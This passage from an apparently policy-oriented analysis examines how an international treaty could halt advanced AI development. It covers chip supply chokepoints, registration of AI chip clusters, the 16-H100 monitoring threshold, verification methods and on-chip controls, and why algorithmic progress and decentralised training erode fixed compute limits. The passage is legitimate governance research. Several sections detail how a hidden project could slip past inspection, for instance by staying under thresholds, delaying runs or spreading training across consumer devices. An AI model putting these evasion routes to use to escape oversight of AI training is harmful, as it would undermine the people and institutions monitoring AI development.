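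A chokepoint works only if the government that controls it is willing to close it. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in late 2026, would press allies to stop selling most DUV machines to China and would end the servicing of those already there. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily, reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and that the EU's trade commissioner also objected. People's Daily has an interest in publicising such quarrels, but IO+ also reports that the Dutch government wants the bill withdrawn. Washington has been inconsistent too, letting Nvidia keep selling advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

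Ending maintenance might also help China learn to build its own machines. In *Lithography War*, the pseudonymous lithography specialist @lithos_graphein (2026) asks what would happen to the estimated 350 advanced machines in China if ASML had to abandon them. According to the Hindustan Times, the specialist thinks they would probably go to a Chinese lithography company, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart.

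### How long a new supply chain would take

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need "a decade or more" to rebuild the necessary infrastructure. They give no calculation for this estimate. They add that developing the ability to make chips would be conspicuous, giving other states a chance to intervene.

China's attempt to build an EUV machine is a partial test of their estimate. TrendForce (2025), citing Reuters' sources, reports that engineers completed a prototype in early 2025 using components from older ASML systems. By December 2025 it could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but the sources think 2030 is more realistic. The effort involves thousands of engineers, according to Asia Times, and Chinese suppliers reportedly still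 cannot match Zeiss's mirrors. On the sources' schedule, even a rich state with salvaged parts would need about five years to go from a prototype to working chips, and mass production would take longer. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that a Chinese competitor still had "a very, very long way to go", according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'* (2026), but he was speaking to investors and had an incentive to reassure them.

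A decade is therefore a plausible estimate for a state that has to recreate EUV lithography, though one that starts without China's engineers and parts might need longer. But a state that kept its DUV fabs could make AI chips without waiting for EUV. It would mainly need HBM, along with spare parts for its machines. Chinese toolmakers are getting better at replacing foreign suppliers. Their share of the chipmaking tools sold in China rose from less than 10% in 2021 to more than 25% in 2026, according to a Bernstein estimate in the Hindustan Times. A single dangerous project would need far less than parity with the United States in AI chipmaking, which ChinaTalk says China could approach or even reach within a decade if it kept importing about 90 advanced DUV machines a year.

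An enforcer that wants to rely on the full decade would thus also have to close the DUV fabs, including those that make chips for cars and household electronics. If it leaves them open, it has to keep inspectors inside and accept a shorter warning if a government expels the inspectors. Neither choice would delay a project that already owns enough chips.

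## Finding and monitoring the AI chips already installed

Factory inspections do not cover chips that are already installed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the AI chips sold or delivered worldwide together have the computing capacity of more than 15 million H100s. The estimate dates from January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and the chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice as much as New York City uses.

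The total is out of date, because the stock tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. At that rate, 15 million in January would become about 34 million by October. This fits ChinaTalk's October estimates of more than 30 million for America and China together. Epoch's figures come from company accounts, analysts and press reports, so they show roughly how many chips companies have sold but not where each one is.

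Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of this hardware at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so an enforcer could find most of it by asking those five companies. But if the total were 15 million H100-equivalents, the 29% held by everyone else would still be more than 4 million.

Scher and colleagues argue that the old chips matter even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not on their share of the total. If inspectors found 99.9% of a stock of 15 million, the missing 15,000 could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in less than a day. If the world's stock then tripled, the missing share would fall to about 0.03%, but the run would take no longer.

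Asking owners to report their chips would not be enough either. Some would refuse, and the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. Smuggling already gives grounds for suspicion. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. Sales records would list many of those chips in the wrong country.

### The limits on training

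The MIRI draft limits the number of operations in a training run because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Article IV bans any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors can refuse. The developer must give the treaty's technical body access to all the training code and data, and may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. People can train models below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without telling anyone.

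Developers often train a finished model further to improve its skills or behaviour, which is called *post-training*. The draft bans post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for models that existed before the treaty. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty could not stop people from using these models, but think it could prevent large modifications.

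The main ban was already strict when it was proposed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, three times the limit. The proposal compares the ban to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. It sets the limit below the level expected to be dangerous with 2025 methods, to leave a margin for better ones. That margin shrinks as methods improve, so the head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately for thirty days, and the Executive Council could make the change last. The technical body could also allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology, unless a member of the Council vetoed them.

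### The arithmetic of the 16-chip line

The draft also limits hardware, because inspectors cannot count a training run's operations from outside a building, but chips take up space and have to be bought. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a facility declared to the technical body. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they work together on a task over a network. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if they were in the same building.

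An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 8-bit precision, a format that stores numbers less exactly than the 16-bit format and doubles the chip's speed. If a run achieves half of that speed in practice, 16 chips perform

16 × 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second.

They would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about 7.3 days and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about two years. At 16-bit precision, both times would double. Scher and colleagues call the 8-bit assumptions realistic but optimistic, so they are a sensible basis for a safety limit.

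Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the threshold could thus reach the monitored range in a week but would need two years for a banned run. With 100 chips, a banned run would take 117 days, and with 1,000 it would take less than 12 days. If the treaty exempted clusters of 1,000 chips, it could therefore hardly enforce its training ban.

Scher and colleagues mention that the threshold might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, which would extend the two years to four. They chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are increasingly hard to find. Below the threshold, governments would make only "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales and notice when someone was assembling a larger cluster.

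H100-equivalents are approximate. Epoch AI converts other chips by their maximum 8-bit speed, whereas the draft defines the unit by 16-bit speed, and neither measure fully captures differences in memory or networking. A treaty would need an agreed figure for every chip model, and that figure could determine the legal duties of an owner whose total is near the threshold.

### Registering and consolidating the chips

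Article V gives each government 120 days to locate every cluster above the threshold, register it and bring it into a declared facility. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. Governments update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wants to move AI chips must give two weeks' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction, because somebody might repair it.

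Owners would not necessarily lose their chips. A large data center could stay privately owned and at its existing site once inspectors had installed their equipment. Clusters below about 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move to a larger facility, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage cooperation by buying chips or subsidising electricity, and that the US government could also force owners to sell.

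Consolidating chips reduces the number of sites inspectors have to visit. It also makes the chips easier to disable if a government breaks the treaty, which lengthens the breakout time the remaining members can count on. As a rough guide, the January 2026 stock would fill 1,500 sites if each held 10,000 H100-equivalents, while the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. The largest data centers hold far more than 10,000, so the number of sites could be lower, but only if governments consolidate the small clusters.

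The draft's deadlines are inconsistent. Article V requires the whole process to finish within 120 days, but the staged search in Appendix D allows two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. Owners might report these clusters within 120 days while the authorities spent the rest of the two years looking for unreported ones, but then nobody could rely on the register until the search ended. An unreported cluster of 100 H100s could complete six banned runs in those two years.

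### What can be found at each size

The table shows how hard clusters of different sizes are to find. The judgments, times and deadlines come from Scher and colleagues. The times assume H100s running at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | How hard to find | Deadline for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
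| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging | Year 2 |

The largest clusters are easy to spot because they use so much power. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. A site like that needs a substation and large transmission lines, and it gives off heat that satellites can detect. Satellite images are very useful down to about 10,000 chips and somewhat useful at 1,000. Sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, so satellites and electricity records would be little help in finding them.

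To find smaller clusters, the authorities would depend on methods such as comparing manufacturers' sales records with owners' declarations, interviewing technicians who build data centers, inspecting suspicious sites and posing as buyers or sellers on the black market. For clusters of close to 16 chips, Scher and colleagues rate even inspections and interviews as only somewhat useful. They also say it is unclear how easily anyone could find clusters of 1,000 chips, so the ten-day deadline for those seems ambitious. However, they expect governments to start looking before the treaty takes effect.

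These methods work best when a government wants to find the chips in its own country. A government would have a harder time showing other governments that it isn't hiding a project. Foreign inspectors could check samples of sales records, demand access to suspicious sites and talk to whistleblowers, while intelligence agencies continued their own searches. The inspectors might also visit every aluminium smelter because smelters, though unconnected to AI, use about as much power as large data centers.

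*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) addresses an easier problem, which is how states could check projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. It draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. It leaves out smaller projects partly because checking them could mean intruding on smaller clusters and even consumer hardware. At the speed assumed in the table, 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten times the limit in the MIRI draft. So even if all the paper's methods worked as intended, a state might not detect a run that the draft bans, and it would have little chance of finding a cluster of 17 chips.

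Baker and colleagues treat satellites and site inspections as supplements, because a determined state could get around them, while Scher and colleagues rate both as very useful for clusters of 10,000 or more chips. Both may be right, but about different kinds of data center. Satellites can easily find commercial data centers, which hold most of today's chips, if nobody has tried to hide them. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but that governments might build some as they recognise the strategic importance of AI.

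Baker and colleagues would prefer to rule out hidden clusters by tracking samples of chips from the factory to their destruction and by using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They admit that chips already in use would be a challenge, because nobody has tracked them from the start. Whistleblowers and interviews are promising for large projects, which employ hundreds of people who might reveal a violation, but a small cluster needs only a few people.

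*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the work, says the report covers five families of possible agreements and how to verify them without exposing either side's most important secrets. The team deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, according to IAPS's *Verification for International AI Governance*, so the report is a useful check on proposals that assume cooperative governments. But it is not fully independent of the other two studies, because Aaron Scher co-wrote both this report and the MIRI draft, and Miles Brundage worked on both this report and the paper by Baker and colleagues.

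### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector can know where a chip is without knowing what it is computing. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other work. That difference of 1.5 million is larger than China's entire stock, as estimated on ChinaTalk.

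Under Article VII, operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors would continuously check these declarations on site. According to Baker and colleagues, a full check requires inspectors to confirm that the operator ran the declared program, that the rules permit it, that the chips did nothing else and that there are no undeclared clusters. A state planning a violation would try to exploit the weakest of these checks, so improving the others would add little.

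Suppose an operator declares that its chips spent a week answering questions with an old model. Inspectors could rerun random samples of that work on chips they trust and check whether the answers roughly match. They could also measure the data center's electricity use to estimate how many operations its chips performed. If the declared work accounted for only half of those operations, the operator would have to explain the rest. As another check, devices attached to the network could record samples of the data passing between chips.

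These measurements have margins of error, and in a large facility even a small error covers many chips. If inspectors could not account for, say, 1% of the work in a data center with 100,000 H100s, the missing work would equal that of 1,000 chips, enough for a banned run in 12 days. Baker and colleagues think such devices are mainly suited to rules under which a small amount of undeclared computing is not a major concern. They are poorly suited to a blocking mandate with limits as low as those in the MIRI draft.

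Inspectors could also make prohibited training impractical instead of trying to detect it. With 2025 methods, chips must exchange much more data during training than during inference. The draft would let the technical body require slow connections between chips, so that a data center could run finished models but not train large new ones. The body could also limit the chips' speed. If inspectors still could not be sure what the chips were doing, Article VII would require the operator to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

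Some owners would resist continuous inspection, including armies and intelligence agencies, which have clusters well above 16 H100-equivalents that may have nothing to do with AI. The draft allows more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other members might consider this unfair. The arrangement would also give inspectors the least access to the buildings where a government could most easily hide a project.

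Article VII is mainly designed to stop new training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could advance superintelligence much just by running. If a model could, inspectors would need to know what its users were asking it to do, as well as whether the chips were training anything.

### On-chip monitoring in 2026

Inspectors would have less to do if AI chips could report their own activity. Many modern chips already have *secure boot*, a feature meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software. That software could log every program the chip runs and sign the log with a secret key stored on the chip, so inspectors could tell if someone had altered it. Another feature, *Confidential Computing*, lets two parties run an agreed test without revealing their data to each other. An inspector could use it to test a model without seeing its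 weights. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions, and the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with the AI company Anthropic.

Baker and colleagues doubt that the current generation of chips or the next one is secure enough to keep out a determined government. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in its own and AMD's versions of such technology in 2024 alone. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with a software update, but hardware flaws usually last as long as the chip does. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

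A 2024 study by Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand a competent state that feared being caught. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought the work would still take two to five years. They hoped engineers could then add the controls to existing chips within another one or two years, provided governments already knew where the chips were. On these estimates, most installed chips would have reliable controls between late 2028 and late 2032. Governments therefore cannot wait for the controls before searching for existing chips.

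There is little public sign that the schedule has shortened. Research on verifying compliance with AI rules began only in 2020, a month before the release of the language model GPT-3, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Harack's *AI Verification* (April 2026) still discussed what new tools could make possible. Funding has been small for technology a treaty might depend on. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one leading approach in 2024, about the price of 130 H100s, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for this kind of work after an announcement in 2025.

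Better on-chip controls would also give the enforcer more power. The draft would let the Executive Council remotely disable chips if it could not verify what they were doing. An American hospital or a Chinese bank that rented time on those chips could lose service because of a dispute between governments. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, which would make abuse harder but also slow the response to a real violation. Until reliable controls exist, inspectors have to keep visiting the buildings. If training methods improve in the meantime, inspectors may have to look for clusters of fewer than 16 chips.

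## Why a fixed limit on computing power weakens each year

A limit on computing power restricts how many operations a project can perform, but algorithmic progress means developers need fewer operations each year to build a model of a given ability. Researchers measure this progress by how fast the compute needed for that ability falls, so their figures usually include gains from better training data as well as better methods.

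The MIRI draft leaves some margin for this, but Scher and colleagues expect models trained at its limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to be more capable, potentially much more, by the time a treaty could take effect.

### How fast the limit would have to fall

If the compute needed for some ability falls by the same factor every year, then

C(t) = C<sub>0</sub> / g<sup>t</sup>

where C<sub>0</sub> is the compute the ability needs today, g the yearly gain in efficiency and t the number of years that have passed. At g = 3, an ability that needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP now will need a third as much in one year and a ninth in two. After about 4.2 years it will need a hundredth, or 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, a run just too large to be legal today would by then have shrunk to one that nobody has to report.

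The ceiling on unmonitored hardware has to fall at the same rate. Sixteen H100s take about two years to complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. After about 2.5 years of progress at g = 3, a single H100 could get the same result in two years, so the ceiling would have to drop from 16 to one to give the same protection. The table gives the same calculations for higher values of g.

| Yearly gain (g) | Time until 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP does the work of 10<sup>24</sup> | Time until the ceiling must fall from 16 H100s to one | Length of the two-year run on 16 H100s after one year of progress |
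|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 2.5 years | 8 months |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 1.5 years | 4 months |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 1 year | 6.5 weeks |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 8 months | 12 days |

These extrapolations assume that progress continues at a constant rate, although a blocking mandate would disrupt the research behind that progress. They also don't show when 16 chips will be enough for a superintelligence, because nobody knows how much compute one would need today.

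Fast progress also gives a secret project a reason to wait. At g = 3, the owner of 16 H100s who faced a two-year run would finish four to five months sooner by leaving the chips idle for about nine months and then starting with improved methods. During those nine months, inspectors would have no illegal training to detect.

### Where the estimates come from

The figure of about 3 times a year comes from the history of language models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error L from its number of weights N and the amount of text D in its training data:

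L = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

E is the error that remains however large the model and its data are, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and his co-authors then let N and D grow exponentially with the year of publication, as if each newer model were larger and had more data than it did. They calculated the rate of algorithmic progress from the growth rate that best fitted the models. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only *pre-training*, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

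The method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Some laboratories have better ones, and if they also have the largest clusters, it is hard to separate the effects of algorithms and compute. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Ho himself thinks this objection could be devastating.

The estimate of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who used test scores instead of text prediction. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and related each model's score S to its training compute F:

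S = k × log F + b

In this equation, k is how much extra compute raises the score when methods and data stay the same, and b is the quality of those methods and data. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, and found an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year.

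That result depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only twelve models. The second Llama generation alone gives a factor of about 4 a year, and Llama 3.1 gives about 20. With statistical error included, the range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

The highest figures, 16 and 60, come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Its author, Aaron Scher, estimated how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he drew a line through the models that set successive records for reaching it with the least compute. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards lines with more data fell about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher estimated a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

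Scher checked the result against two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one came out seven and a half months after the older, performed better and took about a tenth of the compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. But the individual lines in his analysis ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this spread as evidence that the method was unreliable. The critic added that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and that newer models use more compute when they run, which offsets some of the saving in training. Yet the same critic expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall almost thirteenfold in a year, not far from Scher's forecast of twentyfold.

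Ho has since raised his own estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he guesses that progress is about 10 times a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, the ceiling would have to fall from 16 chips to one in about 14 months. Ho warns that his guess might change from day to day, and that the error bars on published estimates for pre-training range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year.

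Agreement between estimates can be misleading as well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that all imply a halving time of six to eight months. One is from the 2024 study, and another is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a fourfold improvement each year. The third is from a study of AI prices, which measures the cost of running models rather than the compute needed to train them.

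The measured effect of better algorithms also depends on the level of performance researchers choose as the test. Early models could reach an easy level with somewhat more compute, so algorithms seem to matter little. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* points out that for a hard level, early models might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute, which makes algorithms seem to explain nearly everything.

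For a blocking mandate, the most important distinction is between catching up to existing abilities and reaching new ones. Developers catching up can use *distillation*, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. But distillation requires a more capable model to copy, and nobody has built a superintelligence. Scher's figures of 16 and 60 are therefore better evidence of how fast today's best abilities would spread under a treaty than of how fast a secret project would approach superintelligence.

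### Would a cap on compute slow the progress?

All these estimates cover years in which developers were also buying far more chips. The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If algorithmic progress depends on this growth, a limit on compute would slow that progress and stay effective for longer than the table suggests.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without important innovations dating from 2012 to 2023. At small scales, the innovations they tested reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of ten in total. They estimate that other published innovations saved less than another factor of ten. The combined gain is therefore less than 100-fold, whereas the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over the same period.

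Much of the gap may come from innovations that save more compute in larger runs. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM and underlies today's language models. To reach one level of performance in the experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and to reach a higher level it needed 29 times less. Gundlach and his co-authors extrapolated this trend to 2023 budgets of about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, where an early transformer would need 352 times less compute.

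Algorithmic improvements can account for a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold by 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. A developer whose runs had stayed at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold over the same period.

This finding could help the enforcer in two ways. First, developers need large runs to benefit fully from such methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which a better algorithm improves AI only as long as developers have enough compute to exploit it. In that case, even if AI systems took over AI research and found much better algorithms, developers would need more chips to get most of the benefit. Second, as the necessary runs got smaller, each new method of this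 kind would save less compute.

The other reason is that researchers may overlook a good method if they can test it only on small models. Some methods might even perform worse at small scale and better at large scale. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations that look good in small experiments fail in large ones. In the forum discussion *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, one participant argued that most algorithmic innovations would never have happened without cheaper compute, because researchers found them by trial and error. Another agreed that expensive experiments slow research, but thought hardware restrictions would still fail eventually.

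The evidence for a strong effect is weaker than it looks. Gundlach and his co-authors used at most about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in their scaling experiments, so their conclusions about 2023 models rest on a very long extrapolation. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, also points out that AI improved in the year before his article without much growth in training compute. He suspects better data explains this.

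The cap in the MIRI draft would still leave researchers plenty of compute for experiments. Sixteen H100s could complete a run of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in about 11 minutes, or thousands of such runs in a month. At 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the largest run that needs no approval, they could complete one a week. Gundlach and his co-authors saw the transformer's advantage grow in experiments that used far less compute than that, though they already knew which design had won.

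Progress at a fixed small scale gives a rough idea of the progress that might continue under a cap. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), combined model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations with at most 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Replacing both the 2019 design and the 2019 data gave a gain of 1.57 times a year. The small-scale results of Gundlach and colleagues, combined with estimates for better data and other improvements, suggest a similar rate: a factor of about 76 between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 1.5 a year.

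At 1.57 times a year, the ceiling would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in about six years instead of two and a half. A total ban on large experiments might slow progress further, because the people who made these improvements often had large clusters to learn from. But Patel and Han tested only public methods and data, and some of those methods may help more at larger scales.

The large share of progress that comes from data is a problem for an enforcer that controls only hardware. Someone can filter a collection of text without a large cluster, and the MIRI draft would let people keep running existing models, which can write new training material. Patel and Han warn, however, that the supply of web text is finite and that careful filtering may help large models less. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge sees signs that new algorithms are also contributing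 more than they did between 2022 and 2024, such as in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Most of the studies above capture that kind of progress poorly or not at all.

### A sudden advance

A yearly average can hide large jumps. Gundlach and his co-authors describe long periods of small refinements between rare changes of design, and suggest that future progress may also depend on new designs. If someone found a method that reduced a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by a factor of 352, the saving they attribute to the early transformer at 2023 scale, the new run would take about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. That is too little to need reporting, and 16 H100s could finish it in two days instead of two years. An enforcer that lowered its ceiling by a third every year would have no time to adjust, and would not know it needed to if the discoverer kept the method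 secret.

The human brain is some evidence that general intelligence needs much less compute than current methods use. Some estimates put the brain at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, or roughly 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> over the first twenty years of life. That is below the MIRI draft's limit on training, and 16 H100s could do the same number of operations in about 15 months. The comparison is loose because estimates of the brain's speed are uncertain, a child starts with abilities that took a very long time to evolve, and nobody knows how to make a computer learn as a child does. Still, an enforcer cannot assume that a dangerous AI will always need a large cluster.

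AI systems might also find better methods much faster than people do. Ho thinks that once AI has automated AI research, there is perhaps a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year. A computation that now needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would then need 10<sup>19</sup>, or 11 minutes on 16 H100s. He considers such a gain unlikely because he expects a shortage of compute to hold automated researchers back. A treaty that capped compute would make that shortage worse. But his estimate is a personal guess, as would be any lower estimate that supporters of hardware controls might prefer.

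### What controlling hardware alone can achieve

An enforcer that sets one limit and never changes it has to allow for all future progress at the start. For the limit to last T years, it must start below the dangerous level by a factor of g<sup>T</sup>, where g is the factor by which progress multiplies each year. A twenty-year halt needs a factor of about 8,000 if g is 1.57 and about 3.5 billion if g is 3. The larger factor would make even a very small training run illegal.

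A 16-fold margin of safety in the ceiling of 16 H100s would last thirty years only if efficiency improved by less than about 10% a year. None of the studies gives a central estimate close to that. Even the rate that Patel and Han measured at a fixed small scale would use up the margin in about six years.

Controlling hardware would therefore gain time, probably several years if progress slows under the cap and perhaps only one or two if it doesn't. That could be valuable to people who expect to solve the alignment problem quickly, but it is far less than the decades that Scher and his co-authors think a halt might need. The enforcer could extend the delay by repeatedly lowering the limit, but it would then have to know how good the best secret methods are, which it cannot learn by counting chips. The limit would also soon reach ordinary computers. At g = 3, once the limit had fallen to one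 H100, it would fall to the level of a typical PC within another one to two years. Otherwise, the enforcer would have to slow the progress in methods by restricting research.

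## Consumer devices and training spread across many sites

A regime that monitors only large clusters does not cover gaming PCs, laptops, phones and small office servers. The MIRI draft would leave anything up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, and one home computer is far below that limit. A single such machine is much too slow for a dangerous training run with today's methods. But owners could combine many machines over the internet, or better methods could make such a run possible on a few of them.

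### The computing power outside data centers

Consumer devices may hold about as much raw computing power as all the world's AI chips, according to the rough estimate in the table. MIRI puts consumer PC hardware at a tenth to a third of the speed of an H100, and the table uses a tenth for gaming cards. The other speeds and all the device counts are round assumptions meant to show the scale.

| Device | Assumed number | Assumed speed (H100 = 1) | Total in H100-equivalents |
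|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards | 200 million | 1/10 | 20 million |
| Other personal computers | 1 billion | 1/200 | 5 million |
| Phones | 5 billion | 1/500 | 10 million |
| Small servers | 10 million | 1/20 | 0.5 million |

At its 2025 growth rate, the world's stock of AI chips would have risen from about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 to about 34 million by October, close to the table's total of 35.5 million. The table's total could easily be off by a factor of three. For example, if the average gaming card were a third as fast as an H100, gaming cards alone would come to 67 million H100-equivalents.

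If all these devices could work as one machine, they would perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the most that the MIRI draft allows in a training run, in about half a minute. They can't, partly because a top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, and the weights of DeepSeek-V3 alone would fill about 42 such cards. Home internet connections are also slow, phones overheat and run down their batteries, and people switch their computers off or need them for something else.

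The owners also have to agree to take part. The largest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). That equals only about 2,450 H100s, or less than a hundredth of a percent of the total in the table. (The comparison is rough, since the two figures may refer to different numerical precisions.)

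However, a dangerous project might not need many devices. On the assumptions above, 10,000 gaming cards have the raw speed of 1,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 12 days. Whether the cards could come close to that depends on how well they can work together.

### Why training needs fast links

During training, each chip processes some of the data and calculates how to adjust the model's weights. The chips must combine their adjustments before they continue, or each would be improving a different model. In a normal data center they do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

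Over a home connection, one such exchange takes roughly

t = 2 × P × b / r

where P is the number of weights, b the number of bits used to send each one and r the connection speed in bits per second. The 2 is there because each computer has to both send and receive. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights. At 32 bits per weight and 60 megabits per second, a typical upload speed for consumers, one exchange would take about 8 days. Training the model required around 235,000 exchanges, so the whole run would last some 5,000 years, and the computers would spend nearly all of that time waiting.

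Low-communication training reduces the waiting by having each computer work alone for longer before it shares its results, which it sends in compressed form. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind found that computers could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. Other researchers split the model, so that each computer holds only part of it and needs less memory. Larger models can make this easier. When a model's layers become twice as wide, the computers send one another about twice as much data but do four times as much arithmetic, so they spend a smaller share of their time communicating.

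These methods waste some computing power, and the waste grows with the number of participants. Training eight copies of the model instead of one has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need about six times as many operations as a data center. The 10,000 gaming cards would then need about 70 days instead of 12, even if they never had to wait for data and nobody dropped out. The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, so the real penalty could be much larger or smaller.

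Participants also have different hardware, join and leave during training, and may send faulty results. Epoch AI expects that engineers can solve these problems with enough effort and that slow connections won't limit the size of such runs anytime soon. But it warns that developers have not yet tested many of the methods at large scale or in combination.

### Training runs over the internet so far

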